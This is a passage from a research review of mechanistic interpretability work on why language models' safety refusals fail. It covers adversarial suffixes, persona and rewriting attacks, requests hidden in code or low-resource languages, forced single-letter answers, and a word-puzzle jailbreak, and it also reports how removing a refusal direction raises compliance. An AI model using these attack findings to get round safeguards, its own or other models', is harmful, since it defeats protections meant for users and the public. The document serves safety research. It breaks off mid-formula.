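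| Rules against refusal wording | 0.4% | 0.8% | 0.0% | 4.6% |
| Request split into pieces | 0.0% | 0.0% | – | – |
| Adversarial suffix written for each request | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | – |
| Request for an encyclopedia article | 13.1% | 10.0% | 0.4% | 5.7% |
| Random vector | 66.2% | 56.5% | 61.3% | 71.4% |

Random vectors of the same length stopped some attacks, occasionally because the reply no longer addressed the question. Jailbreak vectors stopped far more and usually produced a direct refusal. They transferred between attacks that Wei and colleagues had attributed to competing objectives and those attributed to mismatched generalization. Adding jailbreak vectors to plain harmful requests made the models comply 27% to 93% of the time, compared with 0% to 19% for random vectors. Ball and colleagues conclude that the attacks share a component.

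Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They collected 10,800 jailbreak attempts based on 300 harmful requests and 35 attack methods, and ran them on five models. For each model, they trained probes on the activations at the last token of the prompt to predict whether an attempt would succeed. When the training and test sets contained the same kinds of attack, the probes' accuracy was above 80% in three models and at least 70% in the other two.

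Kirch and colleagues then took the ten most successful attacks, trained probes on nine and tested them on the tenth. Average accuracy was typically below 70%, and many probes did worse than random guessing. The exception was Ministral 8B, which they describe as not safety-tuned. They infer that different attacks exploit different features of the prompt, but add that universal features may still exist in a form their probes couldn't detect.

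The dispute is partly about what counts as a shared mechanism. In Ball and colleagues' experiment, the model generally refuses the plain request and answers the jailbroken one, so every jailbreak vector should contain a shift away from refusal, whatever the attack. Suppose each vector is the sum of that shared shift and an attack-specific part of equal length, all at right angles to one another. Any two vectors then have a cosine similarity of 0.5. Ball and colleagues measured similarities mainly between 0.4 and 0.6, so their result is compatible with attacks that share only the loss of refusal. In that case, subtracting any of the vectors would restore refusal without showing how the attack had removed it.

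The probes' failure to transfer is also weaker evidence than it looks. Success rates differed greatly between attacks, so a probe could do well on the attacks it was trained on partly by detecting which attack was used. This doesn't help it predict whether a new attack will succeed, and can even make its predictions worse. The probes also predicted whether the reply would fulfill the harmful request rather than whether the model would refuse. A vague or incoherent reply counted as a failed attack even if it contained no refusal.

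Still, if loss of the refusal signal explained success in every case, we would expect a probe at the last token to pick it up and transfer better than these did. Kirch and colleagues trained new probes instead of testing a fixed refusal direction, so their result doesn't rule out a shared loss of refusal. It does show that a model can't simply learn from nine examples of successful jailbreaks to recognize a tenth.

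The most plausible reading of the two studies is that many attacks leave the model with too little refusal signal, but do so in different ways. Ball and colleagues found some sign of these differences when they plotted how each jailbreak changes the activations. The prompts grouped by type of attack. Even the adversarial suffixes formed a group, although each string was different and none had a readable meaning.

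### Different traces for different attacks

*HARC* compared three attacks by measuring the harm and refusal signals separately. Its main results come from layer 27 of Llama 3.1 8B, where the directions for the two signals are nearly at right angles, and it reports similar patterns in Qwen2.5 7B. It left out adversarial suffixes because Arditi and colleagues had already analyzed them, so the last row of this table uses their refusal result and Zhao and colleagues' harm result.

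| Attack family | Closest failure mode in the 2023 account | Harm signal before the reply | Refusal signal before the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona that the model must adopt | Competing objectives | Present | Suppressed |
| Repeated rewriting of the request | Unclear | Suppressed | Present |
| Request hidden in code | Mismatched generalization | Suppressed | Suppressed |
| Adversarial suffix | Unclear | Mostly present | Suppressed |

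The first and third rows are what we would expect if the two failure modes have different internal causes. The persona attack gives the model a competing instruction in ordinary English, and the model represents the request as harmful but doesn't refuse. The code attack puts the request into a format that refusal training probably covered less well. The attack succeeds, so the model can evidently process the request, but it doesn't represent it as harmful before replying.

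The rewriting attack is harder to explain. In its summary, *HARC* says that successful attacks suppress the refusal direction, but this one activated it and the model still complied. A model that refuses whenever its refusal signal passes a threshold shouldn't comply if the signal is strong enough. Perhaps the late-layer measurement misses what controlled the decision earlier, or perhaps something overrode the refusal signal. *HARC* did not test either possibility with an intervention.

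During the reply, the harm signal became strong under the persona and rewriting attacks and rose more moderately under the code attack. Under a rewriting attack, the model can therefore fail to recognize harm at first but later represent its own output as harmful. *HARC* measured each type of attack at the token where its signal peaked, so these values are peaks rather than typical levels.

Three attacks are too few to establish a general rule, and the same type of attack can have different internal effects in different models. Zhao and colleagues found this with prewritten scripts, and Yeo and colleagues found it with disguised requests. In *NeuroBreak* (2025), which presents a tool for exploring jailbreak mechanisms, one expert user concluded that some attack families share a failure pathway, while rewritten instructions use a different one. This is only one user's interpretation, but it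 also separates rewriting from the other attacks.

The evidence suggests that some attacks leave the harm signal intact while others weaken it. Which of these an attack does depends only partly on whether it exploits competing objectives or mismatched generalization. It also depends on the model and on how the attack changes the wording of the request.

### Why suffixes fit neither failure mode neatly

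Unfamiliarity alone doesn't explain why adversarial suffixes defeat refusal, although they look like a case of mismatched generalization because safety training is unlikely to include such strings. Random suffixes are just as unfamiliar, and they left the refusal signal high in Arditi and colleagues' experiment. Adversarial suffixes differ from random ones because an attacker selects them for their effect on the model.

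That effect points toward competing objectives, since the usual method searches for strings that make an agreeable opening more likely. After such an opening, the model's tendency to continue fluently works against refusal. In *Circuit Discovery Helps Detect LLM Jailbreaking*, Mehrbod, Knyazev and colleagues (2025) looked for a small set of connections inside Llama 2 7B that reproduces the model's agreeable first token under suffix attacks. The most important components attended to the system prompt, the request and the suffix at once. Mehrbod and colleagues see this as support for competing objectives.

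A component could attend to several parts of a prompt for many reasons, so this is weak evidence of a conflict between goals. In a more informative experiment from the same study, Mehrbod and colleagues removed the connections while the model chose its first token, then let the intact model write the rest. With their most effective version, the refusal rate was 48% on one set of attacks and 80% on another, compared with 28% and 30% when they inserted a random first token. These connections clearly affect how the reply begins. But the altered model often produced repetitive openings, and they didn't check how removing the connections affected other tasks.

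The competing objectives explanation also leaves out part of what a suffix does. An unreadable string gives the model no explicit instruction to follow, and Ben-Tov and colleagues found that the attack usually still needs the suffix to influence the template tokens, even when the model is given the agreeable opening. Competition in the strict sense also requires a full-strength refusal signal for another objective to override. With the suffix that Arditi and colleagues studied, that signal was already at the level of a harmless request before the reply began.

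Inside the model, suffix attacks are better described as trigger failures, in which the link between harm and refusal breaks down at the template tokens. Mismatched generalization can explain this if refusal training made the link reliable only for ordinary prompts. But it doesn't predict which unfamiliar strings will break the link, and random strings usually don't. An attacker who searches for a string that works on a particular model can find weaknesses that aren't apparent from the amount of safety data or from an obvious conflict between instructions.

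## Why does refusal fail in languages that safety training barely covered?

Translation is the cleanest available test of mismatched generalization because a good translation keeps a request's meaning but can move it into a language that safety data covers far less well. According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), an early behavioral test by Yong, Menghini and Bach in 2023 got past a widely used model's safeguards less than 1% of the time with English requests, and 79% of the time after the requests were translated into low-resource languages, which have little text available for training.

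The test keeps the meaning of a request the same, but it doesn't control for how well the model understands each language. Languages that are rare in safety data are usually rare in pretraining data too. If a model complies with a harmful request in Yoruba, the cause may be too little safety training in Yoruba or a poor understanding of the language.

### How refusal varies with language

In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) translated English requests into 13 other languages with Google Translate. They gave each model 572 harmful requests per language, translated the replies back into English and used WildGuard, a safety classifier, to judge whether the model had complied. The table shows compliance rates for six of the 14 languages.

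| Model | English | German | Chinese | Thai | Korean | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.9% | 3.5% | 11.9% | 10.0% | 29.2% | 82.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 9.6% | 13.5% | 14.9% | 21.0% | 23.4% | 74.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.4% | 1.4% | 3.1% | 4.5% | 7.9% | 56.6% |

Refusal carries over to most of these languages, though less reliably in some, and largely fails in Yoruba. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) points out that Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language in the set, and adds three more. In Qwen2.5 14B, compliance was 4.9% in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik, so Yoruba is not the only language in which refusal largely fails.

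*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) extended the same dataset to 23 languages and grouped them by their share of Common Crawl, a large public collection of web text. On average, the three models tested refused 87.9% of harmful requests in languages with a share above 1%, 78.9% in those between 0.1% and 1%, and 43.9% in those below 0.1%. In the last group, the models refused about 10% of harmless requests, so on average they still treated the two kinds of request differently.

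### One refusal direction for many languages

Refusal in different languages seems to rely on a shared mechanism. If models had instead learned a separate one for each language, a language without safety data might have none. To test this, Wang and colleagues computed the refusal direction from English requests and removed it while models processed requests in other languages. Compliance rose sharply in every language tested. Even in Yoruba, where Gemma already complied 57% of the time, it rose to 87%.

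Removing a direction taken from German, Chinese or Thai had much the same effect, raising compliance to around 90% or more in the languages where the models normally refuse. The directions were nearly parallel, which explains why one can replace another.

Adding the English direction had the opposite effect. Gemma's compliance fell to 0% in most languages and from 58% to 28% in Yoruba. Ivanova found a similar partial drop in Qwen2.5 14B, from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik. These models can therefore refuse many requests in these languages if something activates the refusal direction, but the requests themselves usually don't activate it enough.

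Directions computed from languages where the model rarely refuses transfer much more weakly to other languages. Removing the Bashkir direction left compliance in English almost unchanged, at 6%. Ivanova concludes that such directions do not reliably control refusal in any language. This is slightly too strong, because removing the Tajik direction raised compliance from 25% to 72% in Belarusian and from 5% to 33% in English. The difference-in-means method also needs requests that the model tends to refuse, and there are few of these in a language where it answers nine out of ten harmful requests. The Bashkir and Tajik directions may therefore be weak more because the calculation had too few refused requests than because the model has a separate refusal mechanism in those languages.

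### Poor separation or a low signal

If languages share a refusal mechanism, something must keep harmful requests in some of them from activating it. Wang and colleagues propose that models separate harmful from harmless requests less clearly outside English, at the layer from which they took the refusal direction. They measured this with the silhouette score, which compares two average distances for each request:

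s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

Here a is the distance from the request's activations to those of its own group (harmful or harmless), and b is the distance to those of the other group. With a = 4 and b = 8, the score is 0.5; with a = 4 and b = 5, it is 0.2. In Llama, the average score was 0.50 for English but 0.22 to 0.24 for German, Chinese and Thai. The harmful requests that models answered lay between the harmful and harmless clusters, as one would expect if they were hard for the models to classify.

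Poor separation can't explain why Llama fails in Yoruba. Yoruba's separation score in Llama was 0.32, higher than German's 0.22, yet Llama complied with 82.9% of harmful requests in Yoruba and 3.5% in German. Wang and colleagues attribute the high Yoruba score to compact clusters. Poor separation may explain some other failures, because in the larger Qwen model Ivanova tested, scores fall roughly as compliance rises, from 0.36 in English to 0.17 in Belarusian and 0.05 in Bashkir.

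A silhouette score doesn't measure where the two groups lie relative to the refusal threshold. In the earlier toy example, harmless requests had an average projection of 1.4, harmful ones averaged 6.4, and the model refused above 3.9. Suppose translating the requests lowers every projection by 3. The averages become −1.6 and 3.4, still as far apart, but the model now answers the average harmful request because 3.4 is below the threshold.

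Aziz and colleagues found a shift of this kind. They computed one harmfulness direction from ten high-resource languages and projected requests in all 23 languages onto it. They measured how well the scores separated harmful from harmless requests with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one (0.5 is chance). The AUC was above 0.85 in most languages and far above chance in all of them, including some in which a model refused fewer than a quarter of harmful requests. But harmful requests scored lower on average in low-resource languages, and the AUC does not change when all scores fall by the same amount.

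They then added the direction to the activations at increasing strengths. In Qwen2.5 7B, this restored many refusals in low-resource languages, but reaching the highest refusal rate required a higher strength than in high-resource languages. The shift in scores is probably part of the cause, since compensating for it changes the behavior.

Their direction, like Arditi and colleagues', may mix harm with refusal. A lower score could therefore mean that the model represents the request as less harmful, or that its representation of harm produces less refusal signal. Either way, the information that separates harmful from harmless requests is still present, but the signal falls below a threshold that works in English.

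### Below-threshold signals in Minionese

Ifebi and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Aya Expanse 8B in 18 languages, which they sorted into four tiers by amount of training data. Each of their 385 harmful requests has a harmless counterpart with the same structure, such as a letter that encourages peace instead of one that incites violence. When the requests were translated with no other changes, Llama complied with about 8% of the harmful ones in the tier with the most data and over 70% in the two tiers with the least.

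A separate probe was trained for each language to tell the harmful requests from the harmless ones. In the top three tiers, the probes reached an AUC of at least 0.85 from early layers onward, even in languages where the models often complied with the harmful requests. In the lowest tier, the probes did worse, and for Yoruba and Zulu they approached chance in the late layers.

Ifebi and colleagues infer two kinds of failure. The first, subthreshold activation, corresponds closely to trigger failure. The second, semantic recovery failure, is a breakdown in the representation of harm, as in a recognition failure.

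They also suggest why a harm signal might fail to reach the threshold. For each language, they identified the subspace (a small set of directions) that carries harm and measured its angle to the English one. The angle was 40° to 65° in the top tier and 85° to 90° in the lowest. If the refusal mechanism responds mainly to the English representation of harm, only the part of the signal that points the same way will contribute to refusal. This part is proportional to the cosine of the angle, so it would be about 64% of the signal at 50° but only 9% at 85°.

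This is a workshop paper on small models, and several of its results are less clear than the two categories suggest:

- The researchers set the refusal threshold at 0.95 instead of deriving it from when each model starts to refuse. Activations differ in scale: along the main refusal direction, harmful and harmless English requests were 9.7 units apart in Qwen but 2.8 in Llama. One fixed number is unlikely to mark the same point in both.
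- By their own classification, most cases were mixed, with both the harm signal and the refusal signal weakened. They found no purely downstream failures, in which harm is clearly represented and only the refusal signal is missing.
- In Llama and Aya, languages with a stronger harm signal tended to have a weaker refusal signal. In Qwen, the two rose together.
- A probe trained within one language could have learned trigger words instead of harm.

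Ifebi and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational. The test by Aziz and colleagues is stronger on the last point, because a direction from ten other languages can't depend much on the vocabulary of the language tested. It also needs no preset threshold, because adding the direction shows directly whether a stronger signal leads to refusal.

The Minionese benchmark includes three other kinds of text change: mixing two languages in one request, writing a language in a different script, and translating a request back and forth several times. Ifebi and colleagues propose that changing the script destroys the harm representation, while mixing languages disrupts how the model identifies the language. Their main internal measurements use plain translation, so they mostly inferred these explanations from which requests the models answered.

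### Weaker safety or weaker comprehension?

A model that barely understands a language is unlikely to recognize harmful requests in it. Aziz and colleagues gave their three models a multiple-choice knowledge test in four low-resource languages. The models scored between 23% and 35%, and guessing among four options would give 25%. These scores suggest that the models understand very little of those languages.

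The test probably understates how much the models understand, though. Gemma scored only 29% in Swahili, yet it refused 86% of harmful requests in that language and 1% of harmless ones, which it could not have done without understanding many of them. Poor comprehension is a more plausible explanation for Qwen's results in Amharic and Yoruba. In Amharic, Qwen refused 4.4% of harmful requests and 5.4% of harmless ones, so its refusals didn't depend on whether a request was harmful. In Yoruba, it refused 43.5% of harmful requests and 39.8% of harmless ones.

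The best evidence that poor comprehension doesn't fully explain these failures comes from Sarvam-30B, a reasoning model built for English and the major Indian languages. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (Kompella and Mahajan, 2026) found that the model represented harm in nearly the same way in English and five Indian languages. In a middle layer, the harm direction for each Indian language had a cosine similarity of about 0.90 with the English one. But the difference between harmful and harmless requests was larger in English (37.4, against 22 to 25 in the Indian languages).

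When Kompella and Mahajan added the harm direction at every step of the reply, the model refused 65% of the harmful requests in Indian languages that it had previously answered, and only 4% of the harmless ones. Adding a random direction of the same length made it refuse about 13% of the harmful requests. The model could represent harm and could refuse in these languages, but its representation of harm was failing to trigger refusal.

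Sarvam-30B is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many specialized subnetworks, called experts. In a middle layer, the experts most associated with harm overlapped considerably between English and the Indian languages, but by the last layer the overlap was no greater than chance. A harm signal shared by all the languages may therefore have to pass through different experts in each language, and safety training may have prepared only some of those experts. This evidence is correlational, and the researchers didn't test the explanation by changing which experts the model uses.

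### Translation and judging errors

Machine translation could exaggerate the gap by turning a harmful request into something vague or harmless. Wang and colleagues checked their translations by translating them back into English and comparing the meaning with the original. On a scale where 100 is identical, Dutch scored 91 and Yoruba 72. Aziz and colleagues report scores of 88 to 94 for harmful requests in their low-resource languages, but a back-translation can look accurate even when the translation itself would sound odd to a native speaker.

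Aziz and colleagues offer a partial answer using IndoSafety, a set of harmful requests in Indonesian and related languages that native speakers wrote or edited. Given one harmful and one harmless example per language, their best classifiers distinguished harmful from harmless requests with balanced accuracies of 71% to 90%, depending on the model. The harmless requests came from a different dataset, though, so differences between the datasets may have made the task easier.

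Judges add another source of error. Ifebi and colleagues count any reply that WildGuard does not label a refusal as a success for the attack. They exclude replies that are very short, garbled or in the wrong language, but a fluent reply that misunderstands the request still counts. So a compliance rate of 80% doesn't mean the model gave useful harmful answers 80% of the time.

Aziz and colleagues checked their automated judge against human labels on 600 replies in low-resource languages. The labels matched on 92.5% of replies. The judge labeled 32 answers as refusals and 13 refusals as answers, so its errors probably don't explain why measured refusal is so low. Overall, these problems make the exact rates uncertain, especially for the lowest-resource languages, but they are unlikely to account for the whole gap.

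### A study that finds little shared signal

*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (Oppong, Sahil and colleagues, 2026) is more pessimistic. The researchers had native speakers correct translations into Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili and write culturally adapted versions. For each language, they then measured how much of the English refusal direction appears in the difference between the model's activations on harmful and harmless requests. This retained signal is essentially the score that Chowdhury and colleagues use for role-play, with English requests as the reference, so 100% means the signal is as strong as in English.

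The retained signal was below 10% for nearly every combination of language and model, and in several it was negative. The one clear exception was Swahili in Llama, at 27%. Cultural adaptation made little difference to the direction, since the literal and adapted versions had cosine similarities of at least 0.95. The lengths and similarities that Kompella and Mahajan report for Indian languages imply a higher retained signal, roughly 53% to 60%.

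A low value can fit with the high AUCs that Aziz and colleagues found, because a small difference is still easy to detect if requests within each group vary little. Negative values are harder to reconcile with those AUCs. Oppong and colleagues report about −1% for both Swahili and Amharic in Qwen2.5, while Aziz and colleagues could distinguish harmful from harmless requests better than chance in both languages in Qwen2.5 7B. The choice of layer probably doesn't explain the discrepancy, since one team used layer 16 and the other layer 15. However, the teams used different datasets, and one derived its direction from English alone while the other used ten languages.

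Oppong and colleagues studied activations instead of replies and did not intervene on the model, so their results can't show whether the remaining signal would be enough to produce a refusal. The results still suggest that a harm signal may transfer on one set of machine-translated requests but not on another.

### Little internal evidence on encoded requests

Wei and colleagues' original example of mismatched generalization was a request written in Base64, not a translated one. Few researchers have examined what happens inside a model when it receives an encoded request, partly because the small open models they usually study can't read the codes. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that none of the models tested could decode ROT13, a simple letter substitution, and that Llama 3.1 8B could not decode Base64 either.

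The most relevant measurement is in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026). Harm probes on Llama 3.1 performed close to chance on text in ciphers the model could not read, with an AUC of about 0.60. After the model was fine-tuned to read the ciphers, the same probes reached AUCs as high as 0.99 without being retrained. This suggests that once a model understands a new format, it can represent harm in that format without having seen safety examples in it.

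However, the fine-tuning was adversarial, so the experiment doesn't show whether ordinary refusal training would carry over to the new format. In contrast, *HARC* found a weak harm signal before the reply when a request was hidden in code. The two results come from different formats and differently trained models, so they aren't enough to establish what happens with encoded requests in general.

Behavioral tests of encoded requests have a related weakness. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) points out that a model that rejects all encoded text will appear safe even if it detects no harm. To rule this out, researchers have to encode harmless requests in the same way and compare the refusal rates. Wei and colleagues used only one harmless control request, which is too few for a reliable refusal rate, so it is unclear how much the high refusal rates they found for Base64 requests depended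 on the requests being harmful.

### Two faults with different remedies

The evidence shows that a model may answer a harmful request in a language that safety training barely covered because it doesn't recognize the harm (a recognition failure), or because it recognizes the harm but this doesn't trigger a refusal (a trigger failure). People often describe both by saying that safety did not generalize.

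Aziz and colleagues tried to repair the trigger failures. They trained a classifier on activations from high-resource languages and adjusted it with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from the target language. When the classifier labeled a request harmful, they added the harmfulness direction, and otherwise they removed it. In the low-resource languages, refusal of harmful requests rose from 43.9% to 67.2%, while refusal of harmless ones rose only from about 10% to 12.7%. The weights did not change, so the improvement came from information and abilities the model already had.

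The remaining failures differed between models. In Gemma, the classifier had missed the harm in 94% of them. In Qwen, it had detected the harm in 68%, but the model answered even with the direction added. Llama's failures were split about evenly between the two types. A model may still have represented the harm in requests the classifier missed, because the classifier could read only ten directions. A weak signal doesn't fully explain why Qwen still answered. In Amharic, the classifier labeled 84% of harmful requests correctly, but in 52% of all cases Qwen answered despite the correct label and the added signal.

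The trigger failures fit mismatched generalization well, and more safety examples or a threshold adjusted to the language could plausibly help. The recognition failures fit mismatched generalization only where the model understands the request well enough to give a useful answer. Qwen may not understand Amharic that well. It would first have to learn the language better, and as it did, its failure to refuse might become more dangerous.

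## Does following instructions compete with refusing inside the model?

Some jailbreaks, unlike translated requests, add an instruction that the model would have to disobey to refuse. Wei and colleagues showed with controls that such instructions matter, but they measured only the models' answers. The experiments that supplied the start of a reply tested a different objective, the model's tendency to continue it.

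### What would count as direct evidence

To show directly that following instructions competes with refusing, researchers have to separately identify two signals inside the model, one that pushes toward refusing and one that pushes toward following the instruction. They also have to show that both signals are active on the same prompt, that their relative strength decides whether the model refuses, and that changing either one can change the outcome.

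Neither a low refusal signal nor a refusal that returns after an intervention meets this standard. Suppose a model refuses whenever its refusal signal R is larger than its compliance signal C. On a plain harmful request, R is 6 and C is 2, so the model refuses. Someone then adds an instruction, and the model complies. The instruction may have raised C to 9 and left R at 6, overriding an intact refusal signal. Or it may have lowered R to 1 and left C at 2, so that no strong refusal signal formed. Canceling the instruction's internal effect brings back the refusal in both cases, so researchers have to measure R while the model is complying to tell them apart.

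*The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* comes closest to this standard, but it tests continuation rather than instruction following. In two 7-billion-parameter models, strengthening the safety heads lowered harmful compliance, and strengthening the continuation heads raised it. Some of this opposition follows from the method, because the researchers had sorted the heads by their effect on attack success. They also studied only one family of attacks.

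### A demand for a single letter

Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026), in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, studied the instruction to answer with one letter and nothing else, which leaves no room for a refusal. They used WMDP, a benchmark of 3,668 four-choice questions that measure hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. In the multiple-choice condition, the prompt contained the options and the instruction to answer with a letter. For the open-ended condition, the researchers removed the options and reworded the question where necessary. They tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, and ran each open-ended question ten times on Llama and eight times on Qwen.

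Llama refused in about 10% of the open-ended runs and Qwen in about 1%. In the multiple-choice condition, refusals almost disappeared, even on questions that Llama had refused in most of its open-ended runs. Llama answered those questions correctly about as often as the ones it never refused, so it wasn't just guessing. Some of the difference between formats could be reasonable, because a single letter reveals less than a written explanation.

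The researchers then varied the prompt to see which part mattered. They used questions that Llama mostly refused in open-ended form, and used the probability that its reply would begin with "I" as a proxy for refusal. In the open-ended runs, 99.5% of Llama's refusals began this way, compared with 1.7% of its other replies. The probability was about 0.5 when the prompt contained only the question and the options. Adding a sentence that introduced the item as a multiple-choice question left it between 0.34 and 0.52. Adding an instruction to answer with a letter cut it to about 0.05, wherever the instruction appeared in the prompt and in all three wordings tested. The multiple-choice layout alone therefore doesn't suppress refusal in Llama.

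Epifantsev and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between Llama's activations and a refusal direction computed from a separate dataset. The last column of the table shows each similarity on a scale where the harmless control is 0% and the harmful reference requests are 100%.

| Prompts (Llama 3.1 8B, layer 11) | Similarity to refusal direction | Position on the scale |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless control | 0.03 | 0% |
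| Mostly refused questions, multiple-choice | 0.035–0.038 | 2–3% |
| Mostly refused questions, open-ended | 0.11–0.12 | 26–29% |
| Harmful reference requests | 0.34 | 100% |

Epifantsev and colleagues describe the refusal signal as roughly three times weaker in the multiple-choice format than in the open-ended one. The gap is much larger when measured from the harmless control, with hardly any signal left in the multiple-choice format. Cosine similarity can exaggerate this drop, because it also falls when an instruction adds unrelated content to the activations. But the researchers also estimated at each layer which token the model would produce. The opening of a refusal became gradually more likely from around layer 11 in the open-ended format, while its probability stayed near zero at every layer in the multiple-choice format.

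In Qwen, the similarities were near zero in both formats and there were few refused questions to compare, so the evidence for the internal result comes from Llama.

### Did the instruction override refusal or prevent it?

Epifantsev and colleagues write both that choosing an answer competes with refusal and that it pre-empts refusal. Their measurements fit pre-emption better. The refusal signal was already close to the harmless level at layer 11, but the probability of the correct letter rose sharply only in layers 15 to 18. If the model had formed a refusal and the letter choice had then overridden it, the signal should have been high at layer 11.

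Another of their tests points to the same conclusion. Removing the refusal direction left the letter probabilities essentially unchanged, though it should have made the letter more likely if a refusal signal had been suppressing it. The researchers take this as a sign that the direction carries no information about the answer, but the same result would be expected if there was almost no refusal signal to remove.

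Their evidence for competition comes from switching off the ten attention heads that contributed most to the answer letters. On questions that Llama mostly refused in open-ended form, the probability of the correct letter fell from about 0.77 to 0.64, and the probability of the refusal opening rose from under 0.01 to about 0.05. Switching off random heads from the same layers changed little. This is weak support, for several reasons:

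- The refusal opening had a probability of about 0.5 when nothing in the prompt demanded a letter, so the intervention recovered less than a tenth of what was lost.
- Probabilities sum to one. The researchers chose these heads for their contribution to all four letters, and if the letters become less likely, other tokens have to become more likely.
- The heads are in roughly layers 24 to 31. While the model processes the prompt, later layers cannot affect earlier ones, so these heads can't be the reason that the refusal signal is missing at layer 11.
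- The effect did not appear in Qwen, or in Llama when the system prompt demanded a letter.

In Llama, then, the demand for a letter seems to prevent a refusal from forming. In the example with R and C, the demand mainly lowers R. Epifantsev and colleagues did not identify what lowers R.

### Conflict or an uncovered format?

If a refusal never forms, either a conflict between goals or missing training data could explain it. Safety training may contain few examples in which the model has to refuse a prompt that demands an answer letter. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) provide behavioral evidence on both explanations in *When Choices Become Risks*. They wrote 300 harmful questions, each with four harmful options, and put them to 14 models in Chinese and English. The formats ranged from an open question to a demand that the model choose an option, justify it and add further detail. A bare letter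 did not count as concrete harmful content. In English, the average share of replies with such content rose from 5.0% for open questions to 51.7% when the model had to choose and explain.

Chen and colleagues describe this as instruction following competing with harmlessness, though they make no claim about internal mechanisms. Their best evidence comes from adding a fifth option that let the model refuse. Refusing then no longer meant disobeying the instruction, and attack success fell from 34.3% to 1.3% in GPT-4o and from 96.7% to 6.7% in DeepSeek V3.2. The extra option may also have reminded the models that they could refuse. In Llama 3.1 8B, the model that Epifantsev and colleagues studied most closely, attack success fell only from 70.0% to 64.7%. If Llama forms no refusal under such a demand, giving it a permitted way to refuse should make little difference.

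Other results fit the missing-data explanation better. When the prompt also asked for a concrete procedure, the attack success rate for Llama on the Chinese questions dropped from 78.0% to 6.0%. Refusal may have returned because a request for a procedure looks more like the harmful requests in ordinary safety data. If following instructions competed with refusing, the extra instruction should have made Llama more likely to comply. Many models showed some recovery of refusal, but it was weaker or absent on harder questions written by other models.

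Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama on 210 refusals in the choose-and-explain format, mixed with 210 harmless questions in the same format. Attack success on 60 new questions fell from 65.0% to zero, and the model refused none of the harmless test questions. In a first attempt without the harmless examples, the model had learned to refuse harmless multiple-choice questions too. So a small amount of data in the right format was enough to fix the problem for that format. This doesn't rule out competition, because the examples could have taught the model to put safety ahead of format instructions. If so, the model should also refuse more often when given other format instructions, which this experiment didn't test.

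The letter result therefore fits both failure modes. An instruction triggers the failure, as competing objectives predicts. But the internal measurements show no active refusal signal for the instruction to override, and training in the missing format removes the failure, which fits the other failure mode.

### A request that the model recognizes too late

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) revisits a jailbreak that the company's interpretability team had traced in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The prompt asks how to make something dangerous, but hides the thing's name in a word puzzle. The model solves the puzzle in its reply, begins to give instructions, and then stops and refuses. To find out why, the team built attribution graphs, which estimate how much each internal feature contributed to a particular output token.

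Before the reply starts, the model doesn't represent the hidden word. Separate parts of the computation each supply some of its letters, and the model never combines them into a concept. It can therefore write the word without having detected what the request is about.

Writing the word out is still not enough to make the model refuse. At that token, the two features that most plausibly represented harm or refusal reached only about 30% and 10% of their highest levels on an undisguised version of the request. The team suspected that the model had not connected the word with the request for instructions, and an experiment supported this. When they artificially activated a feature for making the dangerous thing, features for harmful requests became active and the model could refuse at once. Activating features for the word in general had much less effect, raising the probability of a refusal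 to 6% at most.

The model makes this link only when it restates the request in its own first sentence. Features for making the dangerous thing then reach about 80% of the level they reach when the request is undisguised, but the probability that the model refuses immediately is only about 5%. Once it has started on the substance of the instructions, it almost always finishes the clause or sentence, then refuses at the start of the next one.

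Grammar and consistency with what the model has already written seem to cause this second delay. In the graph, features that mark the start of a sentence combine with the harmful-request features to produce the word "However", which introduces the refusal. The team tested this by suppressing the sentence-start features. When they held the attention patterns fixed, the model mostly refused without the "However", but when they let the patterns change, it kept complying. Sentence boundaries therefore affect when the model refuses, but partly through changes in attention that the graphs do not capture.

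This reply plausibly contains both failure modes in sequence. At first, the model fails to recognize the harm in a disguised input that it can process, which fits mismatched generalization. Later, the harm signal is active but the model still finishes its sentence, which fits the fluent-continuation part of competing objectives. This second stage comes close to the standard for direct evidence, since two tendencies are present at once and the output shifts between them. However, the tendency opposing refusal is again continuation rather than instruction following. The prompt also told the model to answer immediately, and the team did not isolate the effect of that instruction.

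The follow-up, which Anthropic presents as preliminary, shows how little we can infer about other cases from tracing one. The team changed the disguise so that the prompt spelled out the dangerous word. The model now refused, and the graph contained no features specific to making the dangerous item. The model even refused a harmless question about how to detect one, wrongly describing it as a request to create one. It apparently began to refuse and then supplied a plausible reason. The graphs could not explain why it began to refuse. The team speculates that the spelling resembled jailbreaks from training. If so, this would be another case of a model that has learned to refuse a format.

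### Does reducing sycophancy strengthen refusal?

If models comply with harmful requests partly because training made them too accommodating, making them less so should strengthen refusal. Wang, Zou and Wu (2026), in *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal*, tested this by studying sycophancy, a tendency to flatter users and endorse whatever they say. In each of three Qwen3.5 base models, they found the sparse-autoencoder feature that differed most between sycophantic and independent answers to the same requests.

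They then fine-tuned each model on 1,000 sycophantic answers and 1,000 ordinary ones while artificially adding the feature to its activations. This sounds like a way to increase sycophancy, but it has the opposite effect once the addition stops. If the training data call for a certain level of the feature and the researchers supply part of it, the weights have less to learn. In a simplified model of the process, adding an amount β changes what the weights learn by

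−β × w / (w + ρ)

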